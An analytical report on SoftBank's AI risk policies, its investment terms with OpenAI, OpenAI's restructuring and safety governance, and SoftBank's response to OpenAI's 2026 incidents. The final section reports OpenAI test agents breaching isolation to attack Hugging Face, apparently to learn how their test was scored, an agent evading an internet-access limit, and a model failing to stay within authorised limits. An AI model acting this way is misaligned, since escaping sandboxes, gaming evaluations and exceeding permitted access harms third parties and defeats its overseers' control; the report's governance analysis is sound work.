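This is a sensible process for the harms that a lending agent is most likely to cause, but it would be less useful for dangers in the underlying model. The reviewers could find that the agent reveals customers' salaries, but none of these steps would show them that OpenAI's model could plan a serious cyberattack, so they would have to rely on OpenAI for that information.

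It is also unclear whether SB OAI Japan would go through the same process if it sold the agent. The venture applies the same principles, but SoftBank Corp.'s departments carry out the reviews. SoftBank Corp. describes its role towards its affiliates as supporting them and sharing information, so the venture may have its own procedures.

### How would they treat a $10 billion payment to OpenAI?

SoftBank Group paid OpenAI $10 billion on October 1, 2026, the last of that year's three payments. The table compares such a payment with each step that SoftBank Group or SoftBank Corp. has described.

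| Step | Does it apply to the payment? |
|---|---|
| SoftBank Corp.'s seven principles and four risk levels | No. They cover neither SoftBank Group Corp. nor Vision Fund 2 |
| The Code of Conduct's statements on AI | They bind the people who approve the payment, but are about using AI and not about investing in it |
| Advance review by the Information Security Committee | No. The committee reviews AI that SoftBank Group develops or adopts internally |
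| Yearly assessment of group companies | Almost certainly not, because OpenAI is not a group company |
| Review by the Risk Management Office | Yes, but mainly for financial risks |

SoftBank Group defines its group as the parent, its subsidiaries and its associates. An associate is a company over which an investor has significant influence, which accountants normally presume when the investor holds at least 20% of the votes. SoftBank Group owns about 13% of OpenAI and describes its influence as limited. If it treated OpenAI as a group company, the Legal Unit would have a reason to ask about OpenAI's safety work in the yearly assessment.

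Kiyoshi Ichimura, SoftBank Group's chief risk officer, writes in *Message from Our Chief Risk Officer (CRO)* (Ichimura, 2026) that his office reviews investment proposals before they reach the board or the investment committee. This review may have protected the company from some bad decisions. He focuses on whether SoftBank Group can raise the money, how AI markets might change and how each investment affects the whole portfolio. He also mentions regulation and follows OpenAI's business after each payment, but he does not mention tests of OpenAI's models.

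SoftBank Group therefore has a published procedure for checking an internal chatbot for AI risks, but none for checking an investment in OpenAI. One possible reason is that most companies write AI ethics policies for their own products and staff. An investor may also reasonably leave model testing to the developer, which has the experts and the access. However, SoftBank Corp. reviews agents built on OpenAI's model, even though the same argument would excuse it from doing so.

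If SoftBank Group used its subsidiary's risk levels, OpenAI would easily rank as High because it has a huge number of users, earns a lot of revenue, and sells to banks, hospitals and governments. Executives would then have to discuss OpenAI's AI risks before each payment. These discussions would cost almost nothing compared with $10 billion, but they would achieve little unless the executives were willing to delay the payment.

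### What is a frontier safety framework?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's set of published rules for handling its most dangerous models. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. A typical framework works like this:

1. The developer names capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a beginner to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each.
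2. It tests its models for these capabilities, trying to bring out everything a model can do so as not to underestimate it.
3. If a model gets close to a threshold, the developer protects the weights better and adds safeguards against misuse.
4. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer does not release the model, or stops developing it.

OpenAI calls its own rules the Preparedness Framework. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares version 2 of the framework with 11 other policies. Version 2 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biological weapons if it gives real help to a "novice" with some technical background who wants to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly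 dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering for a biological threat without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must have them during development too if the model reaches Critical.

SoftBank Corp. bases its risk levels on where a system will be used and by how many people, so a simple lending agent can rank as High. OpenAI's thresholds depend instead on what a model could help somebody do. A model can therefore reach High before it has any customers.

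The threshold approach is also weak because the developer chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, all while competing with other labs. So even if OpenAI has kept to its rules, they may not be good rules.

### Did SoftBank sign the Seoul commitments?

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Naver and Samsung Electronics, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. SoftBank did not sign this voluntary pledge, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. In an extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

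Four more companies joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers all 20, and neither SoftBank Group nor SoftBank Corp. is among them. None of the 20 is Japanese, so SoftBank's absence does not distinguish it from other Japanese companies.

Signing the commitments would not have guaranteed that SoftBank published a frontier policy. By METR's count in late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one and six had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Still, outsiders can point out that a signatory promised a framework and hasn't produced one, which they can't do with SoftBank because it didn't sign.

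SoftBank Corp. has joined a different voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima Process, in which companies can answer questions on an OECD website about how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. The questions gave SoftBank Corp. a chance to discuss frontier risk. When asked how it defines "unreasonable risks", it cited its four levels, its sectors and its numbers of users. It answered a question about how it deals with systemic risks by describing its review meetings and committees.

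SoftBank Corp. gave a more useful answer about protecting model weights. It limits access to highly confidential information, adds encryption and multi-factor authentication where needed, and has a programme for detecting insider threats. Frontier models need the same kinds of protection, though usually much stronger versions.

### How do SoftBank Corp.'s checks compare with other companies' frameworks?

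Naver, South Korea's leading search company, is the fairest comparison for SoftBank Corp. because it trains its own language models and puts AI into services for a domestic market. The table uses Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) and SoftBank Corp.'s Hiroshima Process report. METR lists Samsung's framework but did not include it in its comparison, so most of the Samsung column is blank.

| | SoftBank Corp. (April 2025) | Naver (July 2026) | Samsung | OpenAI (Version 2) |
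|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI that it develops or provides | AI services | AI on devices | Frontier models |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | None | None | – | High and Critical |
| Tests | Red-teaming and benchmarks for harmful answers, bias and privacy | Checks for harmful or inaccurate answers and for working as intended | – | Tests of whether a model has reached a threshold |
| Halt rule | No release of a commercial service below its quality standard | No explicit rule, but services must meet safety standards | – | No release at High, or further development at Critical, without adequate safeguards |
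| Outside review | Outside experts on an advisory committee | Advice from independent experts | – | Plans for internal and outside oversight, according to METR |

SoftBank Corp. has a clearer halt rule than Naver. The rule applies to services that the company provides commercially, so it may not cover the Sarashina models that SB Intuitions publishes for anyone to download free.

Naver has moved towards SoftBank Corp.'s approach. Under its 2024 framework, Naver planned to test its most capable models for loss-of-control risks every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold (Naver, 2024). METR found that this version also set conditions for halting deployment. The 2026 version has neither the testing schedule nor an explicit rule for halting deployment. Naver now sorts services by whether they work in a high-risk field, how widely people use them and how much harm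 they could do, much as SoftBank Corp. does. But Naver's board makes the final decisions on safety, while SoftBank Corp. leaves AI governance decisions to its Chief AI Governance Officer.

Naver reasonably explains the change by noting that its services now combine several models, some from other companies, and that the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. According to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026), Naver applied the new process to its "AI Tab" from design to launch. But checking services does not replace testing models. A model that can help with a cyberattack may pass every check as a shopping assistant, because those checks are unlikely to include the requests a criminal would make.

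### Does "only a decision-making aid" conflict with superintelligence?

SoftBank Corp.'s first principle looks incompatible with SoftBank Group's mission. Under the principle, people should use AI only to help them make decisions, so it seems odd to build a system that Son expects to be 10,000 times more intelligent than they are. People should also be "appropriately involved" in the design and development of AI, but Son expects AI to design its own successors.

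SoftBank Corp.'s principle does not formally conflict with SoftBank Group's mission, because the policy does not bind the parent and SoftBank Corp. has no plan to build a superintelligence. This defence is rather technical, however, since the parent controls SoftBank Corp. and both companies own part of the venture that sells OpenAI's agents.

A superintelligence could also, in principle, be a decision-making aid. It might work out ten ways to cure a disease and leave doctors to choose among them. When people take advice from experts who know far more than they do, they can usually get a second opinion from another human expert and see afterwards whether the advice worked. But if nobody can follow the system's reasoning and the results take decades to appear, the person who approves its advice isn't really making the decision, and the principle would be formally met without protecting anyone.

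The conflict is more immediate with AI agents, which SoftBank Corp. already uses and is preparing to sell. An agent that opens files, sends messages and changes records does more than help with a decision. SoftBank Corp. seems to accept this in its internal checks, where reviewers make sure that people can examine or change *important* decisions, to a degree that depends on the risk. This rule is workable but much looser than the principle. The English policy is an unofficial translation, so the word "only" may be stricter than the Japanese original, but the checks would still be looser than the principle.

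SoftBank Corp. could fix this by rewriting the principle to match what it does, but it would be more useful to list the decisions that an agent must never make alone, such as refusing a loan or switching off part of a power network. Staff could apply such a list to a product today, and it would still be relevant if the models became much more capable.

### Does a telecoms company need frontier rules?

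SoftBank Corp. trains no frontier model, so its own models have little need for a frontier safety framework today. Tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive, need rare experts and would probably find little in Sarashina. A copy of OpenAI's framework would cover risks that SoftBank Corp.'s models can't yet pose. California's law on frontier frameworks, which METR quotes, also applies only to large frontier developers.

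But models improve, and a company can write a rule now that requires no work until it is needed. Under Naver's 2024 rule, for example, a large jump in performance would have triggered an early test. METR has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers, which shows that frontier rules can apply beyond the leading labs. SB Intuitions could promise that if a Sarashina model passed a certain score in programming or biology, it would test the model for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights.

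The argument is weaker for the OpenAI models that SoftBank Corp. helps sell, because SoftBank's engineers help decide which of a customer's systems a model can reach. With the patching service, these could include the systems of airports and power companies. If an attacker takes control of a model with strong cyber abilities, or the model acts outside its instructions, it is most dangerous when it can reach systems like these.

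A seller can manage this risk without its own biological-weapons laboratory. It could read OpenAI's test results before offering customers a new model, give the most capable models less access to critical systems, and agree in advance on when to switch them off. SoftBank Corp. could add these measures to its high-risk review checklist fairly easily, because the reviews already bring the right people together.

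None of this reasoning excuses SoftBank Group. It trains no models either, but OpenAI can use its $64.6 billion to train them.

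## Did SoftBank attach safety conditions to its investment in OpenAI?

SoftBank Group has not disclosed any safety condition on its investment in OpenAI, meaning a term that makes a payment, its size or its timing depend on safety tests, reports or limits. The one large condition it attached in 2025 was about how OpenAI divided its profits. OpenAI accepted binding safety duties that year because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on them. Neither SoftBank nor OpenAI has published the investment contracts, so they could contain an undisclosed safety condition.

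### The published terms

The table compares the terms in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) with those that SoftBank Group announced eleven months later.

| Term | March 2025 agreement | February 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $40 billion, including $10 billion for other investors | $30 billion |
| Planned payments | April and December 2025 | April, July and October 2026 |
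| OpenAI's value before the new money | $260 billion | $730 billion |
| What SoftBank received | Rights that would convert into preferred shares after a restructuring | Preferred shares |
| What could shrink a payment | The December payment would fall from $30 billion to $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure in time | None disclosed |
| What could cancel a payment | None disclosed | "Customary closing conditions", which SoftBank does not list |
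| What could change the dates | OpenAI could have until early 2026 to restructure "in certain circumstances" | A stock-market listing could bring forward the July and October payments |
| Safety condition | None disclosed | None disclosed |

The preferred shares in the 2025 agreement carry a "1x liquidation preference". If OpenAI were sold at a low price or closed down, SoftBank would be entitled to its money back before holders of common shares received anything. The preferred shares from both agreements convert to common shares when OpenAI goes public, which would end this protection.

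Customary closing conditions usually require that the company's statements to the investor are still true and that no court has blocked the deal. Some contracts also let an investor withdraw if the company's business has got much worse. Such a clause might have let SoftBank refuse to pay if a disastrous accident had badly damaged OpenAI's business, but it would not have covered a dangerous model that was still profitable.

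SoftBank Group gave mostly commercial reasons for investing. Its March 2025 announcement praised OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity and called OpenAI the partner closest to achieving AGI. In *Message from Our CFO*, Goto (2025) told shareholders that OpenAI would grow and that Arm would gain from working with it, both of which would raise SoftBank's net asset value. He did not mention safety. SoftBank's board left the final terms to Son and Goto in 2025 and to Goto alone in 2026, so Goto could have asked for a safety term both times.

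### What did OpenAI have to change by the end of 2025?

SoftBank Group required OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary to complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the order in which a company's profits go to its investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit was entitled to everything above the cap.

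If an investor put in $1 billion with a cap of ten times, it could earn at most $10 billion, however rich OpenAI became. (The multiple is illustrative, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its caps.) Such a cap costs investors nothing unless the company does extraordinarily well. But Son expects superintelligence to produce enormous profits, so the cap would have cost SoftBank the most if he turned out to be right.

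The condition worked like this:

1. SoftBank Group and its co-investors paid OpenAI $10 billion in April 2025.
2. OpenAI had until the end of the year, or in some cases early 2026, to replace the old waterfall.
3. If it succeeded, it would receive up to $30 billion more.
4. If it failed, it would receive $10 billion more, and the whole round would be worth $20 billion.

A failure would have cost OpenAI more than it saved SoftBank. SoftBank would still have owed the last $10 billion itself, even if other investors had also contributed. With the $7.5 billion it had paid in April, its total would have been $17.5 billion, compared with the $30 billion it actually paid.

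Most news reports described the condition more broadly than SoftBank did. Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts* reported that the December money depended on OpenAI "transitioning to for-profit", and The Decoder's *Softbank leads OpenAI's $40 billion funding round* (2025) gave a similar account. SoftBank's published wording covers who receives OpenAI's profits and does not mention who controls the company.

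This difference matters because OpenAI had originally planned to change both. Its December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025, after the two attorneys general intervened, and completed the rest on October 28. SoftBank Group then paid in full on December 26. So either SoftBank had never required an end to nonprofit control, or it waived that requirement.

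### Who gained and who lost control?

The nonprofit lost general control of the business but kept control over safety decisions. The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose authors include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers at advocacy groups.

| | Before the restructuring | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
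|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over the management of the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints the directors and approves safety decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers over safety and directors |
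| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

Investors gained uncapped profits and a little control. Shareholders can now remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Microsoft received 27% of the company and access to its technology until 2032, including AGI models. Microsoft's earlier rights had excluded AGI.

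The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, became the largest charity in the US, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites The New York Times. But it gave up its claim to profits above the caps, and that claim could have been worth far more if OpenAI built something like Son's superintelligence.

Sam Altman's position as chief executive may also be more secure. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023, though he returned within days. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that dismissing him now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board as before. The claim comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who was an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

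### The safety terms that the attorneys general won

OpenAI's business now belongs to OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. The attorneys general had a say in the restructuring because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

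The two officials agreed not to block the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. These are the most important for safety, from the agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI:

- The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".
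- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all its board meetings and receives the board's information.
- OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission.

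Even if OpenAI's tests show that a new model is below the danger thresholds in the company's own safety framework, the committee can ask for more evidence, require extra safeguards or stop the release. OpenAI Group's directors can't lawfully overrule it on the grounds that a delay would cost investors money. The committee's members owe their duties to the charity's mission, so the attorneys general could go to court if the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

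The committee has used these powers. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said that nobody had pushed back. He gave few details, so it is hard to tell whether the delays concerned serious dangers or routine paperwork.

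The arrangement has several weaknesses:

- OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision.
- The committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company.
- The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, called Class N, and its own board may decide to give them up.
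- Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they largely supervise themselves.

Some of these safeguards already existed. The committee's powers date from September 2024, and the agreement describes its approval right as "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general turned that practice into a commitment that OpenAI can't drop by itself, and added duties such as the annual report.

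SoftBank Group has not disclosed asking for any of these terms. It can't enforce the California agreement because it is not a party to it. The agreement also limits SoftBank's influence. For example, SoftBank needs OpenAI's value to hold up until its own loans fall due in 2028, but the agreement bars OpenAI's directors from considering that when they decide whether a model is safe.

### What rights does SoftBank Group have at OpenAI?

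SoftBank Group's announcements list the shares it bought but no special rights to influence OpenAI.

| Right | What SoftBank and OpenAI have disclosed |
|---|---|
| Board seat | None disclosed |
| Board observer, who attends meetings without voting | None disclosed |
| Vote on appointing directors | None disclosed, and the Foundation has the sole power to appoint them |
| Vote on removing directors | Shareholders can do this by a two-thirds vote, but SoftBank has not disclosed how many votes its shares carry |
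| Information about OpenAI's business | None disclosed |
| Information about safety tests or incidents | None disclosed |
| Veto over training or releasing a model | None disclosed |

No one from SoftBank is among the directors named in OpenAI's *Our structure* or those who joined in 2026. SoftBank could get a board seat only if the Foundation chose its candidate. The Foundation must also approve in writing almost any new shares that carry a vote in director elections, so SoftBank could not have negotiated such a vote with OpenAI Group alone.

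SoftBank's vote could matter if other investors tried to remove a director. The Foundation's stake fell from 26% to roughly 22% when OpenAI sold new shares in 2026, and SoftBank owns about 13%. If every share carries one vote, the two together have more than a third of the votes, enough to stop a removal even if Microsoft and every other shareholder supported it. SoftBank could therefore help the Foundation keep a cautious director. It could also help remove one, but only with support from many other shareholders.

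SoftBank probably has another power under Delaware law, which lets shareholders who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the public benefit. With 13%, SoftBank could sue alone. It would have to persuade a court that the directors had ignored their duty, and a lawsuit would be slow, public and bad for the value of its stake in OpenAI. Suing is meant for a serious breakdown and would be of little use in a dispute about whether to release one model.

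SoftBank values its OpenAI shares every quarter, so it must receive some financial information from the company. It may receive much more, since large investors often negotiate private agreements that give them rights to accounts, forecasts and news of serious problems. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is public, but it sets out the rights of whole classes of shares and would not normally include one investor's private arrangements.

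A stock-market listing should make it clearer whether SoftBank attached safety conditions, because a public prospectus would normally describe any important agreement with a large shareholder. OpenAI filed draft listing papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026, but the filing was confidential, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Any special rights that come with SoftBank's preferred shares would probably end at the listing, when those shares become common shares, so the public may not learn about them until shortly before then.

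### Do SoftBank's investment rules cover AI safety?

SoftBank Group has rules for judging the companies it invests in, but its published descriptions of them do not mention AI safety. It announced the rules in February 2020, a few months after WeWork's failed attempt to go public. They required staff to refer to governance standards when considering an investment (SoftBank Group, 2020). The standards cover the make-up of a company's board, the rights of founders, managers and shareholders, and conflicts of interest.

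The standards also apply to the managers of the Vision Funds, and SoftBank uses them to monitor companies it already owns shares in. Rajeev Misra, who then ran the company that managed the Vision Fund, called them "helpful guidelines" for chief executives. That suggests SoftBank treated them as advice, at least for companies it had already invested in. The announcement mentions AI only in Son's promise to keep investing in companies that speed up "the deployment of AI".

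Applying these standards to OpenAI could still have raised useful questions. A reviewer would have noticed that almost the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and that investors can't elect directors. The reviewer would also have had to consider SoftBank's conflicts of interest as OpenAI's shareholder, customer and future landlord. However, SoftBank designed the standards to protect investors and increase the value of their shares, so a reviewer could easily have seen a nonprofit's power to stop a profitable release as a problem.

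SoftBank Group's rules now include a Portfolio Company Governance and Investment Guidelines Policy. Its *Corporate Governance Report* (2025) says the company uses the policy to bring "sustainability perspectives" into its investment process. Its *Basic policy of corporate governance* similarly describes the policy as a means of evaluating risks and opportunities at portfolio companies. Companies normally use "sustainability" for subjects such as climate, labour and human rights, so someone following the policy might never ask about dangerous capabilities, even though a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is surely a sustainability risk in the ordinary sense.

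SoftBank could change this without a new policy by adding a few questions to its investment review, such as whether outside experts have tested a company's latest model and who has the authority to stop a release. OpenAI could have answered both questions quite easily.

### Did the condition weaken nonprofit control?

The case against SoftBank is that it paid OpenAI to give up safeguards. The nonprofit's directors had to decide whether ending the profit caps was good for humanity, and SoftBank made $20 billion depend on their decision. It also set a deadline while two attorneys general were still reviewing the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* had already warned these officials about the restructuring, arguing that removing the nonprofit's control would threaten OpenAI's founding purpose.

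The documents support only part of this case. SoftBank did not start the restructuring. OpenAI had announced its plan three months before the March 2025 agreement, and Delaware had opened its review in October 2024. SoftBank's published condition did not require an end to nonprofit control, but it did require an end to the old division of profits, and it made delay or refusal very expensive. The year-end deadline may also have helped the attorneys general, since OpenAI needed their agreement by then and so had a strong reason to make concessions.

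OpenAI's main reply is that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit", as Taylor, the chair of its board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The nonprofit does still have the power to appoint directors and control over safety decisions. But the, claim is misleading if it suggests that little changed, because the nonprofit used to control the management of the whole business, and the mission used to take priority over profit in every decision.

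Some critics think even the remaining control is weak. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's later testimony about two formal delays is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but the overlap between the two boards is still a good reason for doubt. Although the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board.

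The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed, because it will receive more shares if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would make OpenAI worth around $5 trillion, based on the starting valuation of about $500 billion implied by the Foundation's original 26% stake. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could influence the committee's decisions about releasing models. The directors are not supposed to consider it, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

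The common defence of SoftBank, that a minority shareholder has little leverage, is reasonable now that SoftBank has made its last payment, but it was much less true in March 2025. That month, the analyst Gil Luria told Reuters that the list of investors able to support OpenAI's plans "may be largely limited to SoftBank". OpenAI accepted a condition that forced it to change its ownership and negotiate with two states. Compared with that, asking OpenAI to publish the results of outside safety tests before the December payment would have been a small request.

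SoftBank had less leverage in February 2026. Amazon and Nvidia were investing in the same round, and other investors had wanted a larger share of the previous round than SoftBank first offered them. If SoftBank had demanded strict safety terms, OpenAI might have found much of the $30 billion elsewhere. SoftBank could still have asked for a modest condition, such as prompt notice of serious safety incidents, which OpenAI would have had little reason to refuse.

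SoftBank has good reason not to set technical thresholds itself, since OpenAI has more expertise. But the attorneys general don't train frontier models either, and Delaware hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, for its review. The officials mostly settled who makes safety decisions, what those people may consider and what information they receive, and left the technical judgments to experts such as Kolter.

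An investor could ask for the same kinds of terms even if it couldn't test a model. It would be less likely to propose the strongest one, which requires directors to ignore shareholders' profits when deciding what is safe.

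## How did SoftBank respond to OpenAI's safety failures in 2026?

SoftBank Group paid OpenAI $10 billion on October 1, 2026, as planned, less than a week after OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. SoftBank made no public request about safety before it paid. Three days later Son warned that superintelligence could be dangerous, but he spoke mainly about bad people getting hold of it. OpenAI's failures that summer instead involved its own systems doing things nobody had told them to do.

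### What went wrong at OpenAI

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. On July 20, a week after the attack, it concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

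OpenAI then slowed down several times. Axios reported on August 18 that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow development, and Altman agreed with him.

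A wider pause followed in late September, covering training, testing and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got round a limit on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

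OpenAI deserves credit for the pauses, since they slowed it down and probably reduced its revenue. But it paused after its agents had reached other people's computers, and it kept releasing models between pauses. On September 3 it began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cyberattacks.

### What was SoftBank doing at the time?

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | SoftBank Group |
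|---|---|---|
| July 1 | – | Pays OpenAI $10 billion |
| July 11–20 | Its agents break into Hugging Face, and it identifies them as the likely attackers | – |
| August 6–7 | Announces that its next model may reach Critical for cyberattacks | Presents quarterly results and signs a $10 billion loan tied to the value of OpenAI's shares |
| August 18–28 | Announces a two-week pause in some training and publishes a report on the break-in | – |
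| September 12–15 | Altman supports slower development | Repays its bridge loan after arranging a new $11.87 billion loan |
| September 25–28 | Pauses work on its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | – |
| October 1 | – | Pays OpenAI $10 billion |
| October 4 | – | Son warns that superintelligence could be "super dangerous" |
| November 10 | – | Reports a quarterly loss of about $7 billion |

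SoftBank Group had a good opportunity to comment on the break-in at its results briefing on August 6. Hugging Face had disclosed it three weeks earlier, although OpenAI did not publish its full report until August 26. A machine-made transcript of the briefing, SoftBank Group's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call* (2026), contains no remark about the break-in or AI safety from the company or the seven journalists who asked questions.

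When Goto talked about safety, he was referring to SoftBank's finances. He said the loan-to-value ratio of 13% was perhaps "even too safe" and that the company might need to invest more. He also reported that S&P had returned its outlook for SoftBank's credit rating to stable after lowering it in March.

Goto presented AI's growing independence as a selling point, praising GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest model, because it "does work autonomously". He also told investors that SoftBank built data centres to help OpenAI and other developers move faster, and that AI would slow down without enough computing power. Five weeks later Altman, the head of SoftBank's largest AI investment, was arguing that the most advanced AI should slow down.

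At the same briefing, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether SoftBank would invest in other developers of language models. The Vision Funds' finance chief answered that it had chosen to put "all of our eggs in OpenAI" because it saw the company more as a partner than as an investment. SoftBank therefore could not move its next payment to a more careful lab, as an investor with stakes in several labs could.

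He also explained that SoftBank values its OpenAI shares mainly at the price from the last funding round, and keeps to that price "in the absence of any significant news". SoftBank left its valuation unchanged through September, so it did not treat the break-in, the pauses or the shelved model as reasons to lower it. This was defensible as accounting, because OpenAI was then seeking new money at a much higher price.

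### Did SoftBank ask for anything before the October payment?

When SoftBank Group announced its July payment, it scheduled the next for October 1, and in August Goto described that next payment as committed. SoftBank's announcements about the investment and its August briefing contain no questions to OpenAI about the incidents, requests for information or new conditions.

SoftBank would have found it difficult to refuse to pay, because it had signed a definitive agreement in February and has disclosed no safety condition that would have let it withdraw. It also had a strong financial reason to pay, because the agreement fixed the price at February's valuation. At OpenAI's later valuation of $1.25 trillion, the shares SoftBank bought for $10 billion would be worth more than $14 billion.

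These reasons explain why SoftBank paid, but not why it asked nothing in public. It could have paid on time and still asked OpenAI what it had to fix before resuming training, without affecting the contract.

SoftBank may well have asked OpenAI about the failures in private. Large investors often prefer this because public doubts could lower the value of their own shares. SoftBank had a particular reason to be discreet in September, because buyers of its junk bonds were unlikely to welcome a public warning about its main AI investment. But if SoftBank did ask privately, outsiders cannot judge whether it pressed OpenAI or accepted its first answer.

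### What danger was Son warning about?

Son spoke in Kyoto on October 4, at an event alongside an international science forum. He said superintelligence could become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands, according to *'Superintelligence Can Become Super Dangerous'*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV. He said people no longer had the luxury of "having human fight against human", and that countries must build trust and work together to control the greater threat from powerful AI models.

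Misuse by people and loss of control over a system need different safeguards. Governments and companies can reduce misuse by restricting who can use a dangerous model, but that does not help if the model itself acts outside its limits.

Son's phrase about the wrong hands clearly refers to misuse. His other remarks are harder to interpret. In *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告*, a Chinese account of the speech, 卜 takes him to mean that powerful models threaten people more than people threaten one another. That threat could include loss of control over the models. He could also have meant that countries that distrust each other will fail to stop criminals from using AI. In either case, he did not say plainly that a system could escape the control of a responsible owner.

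That is roughly what had just happened at OpenAI. OpenAI had built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and no criminal had stolen them, so keeping superintelligence out of the wrong hands would not have prevented the attack. Better isolation and monitoring at OpenAI might have, and the billions of dollars SoftBank was paying OpenAI could have funded both.

Son also left the task of controlling AI to countries. In the published accounts of his speech, he proposes nothing for AI companies or their investors to do, and does not say SoftBank will change its own behaviour. The event was a poor example of the trust he was asking for. He spoke beside Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had come to launch a 17-country declaration on using AI to speed up science, and China was not among the countries that first endorsed it. Constantin adds that the declaration never uses the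 words "artificial intelligence".

Son also did not suggest that development should slow down. He told the same audience that AI's abilities would keep growing exponentially, that AI would start helping robots act in the physical world in 2027, and that AI and learning machines would account for at least 20% of the world economy, or $46 trillion, by 2040.

The warning was still a change of tone, and Bloomberg called it uncharacteristic. In June 2024, Son had told shareholders that people would not have to change their lives much for AGI, and that superintelligence would bring a great improvement. Kathimerini's *Πιο έξυπνη από τον άνθρωπο η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μέχρι το 2034* also reports him saying he thought he had been born to bring about superintelligence. In his June 2026 letter, he touched on control only by describing a superintelligence that would live in harmony with human morality,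 and he did not say what people should do if it didn't.

Son probably does worry about misuse. Although the timing of his Kyoto remarks, three days after the payment, suggests public relations, he had little to gain from alarming people about a technology on which he had staked his company. But his account of the danger was flawed because it left out OpenAI, and therefore SoftBank.

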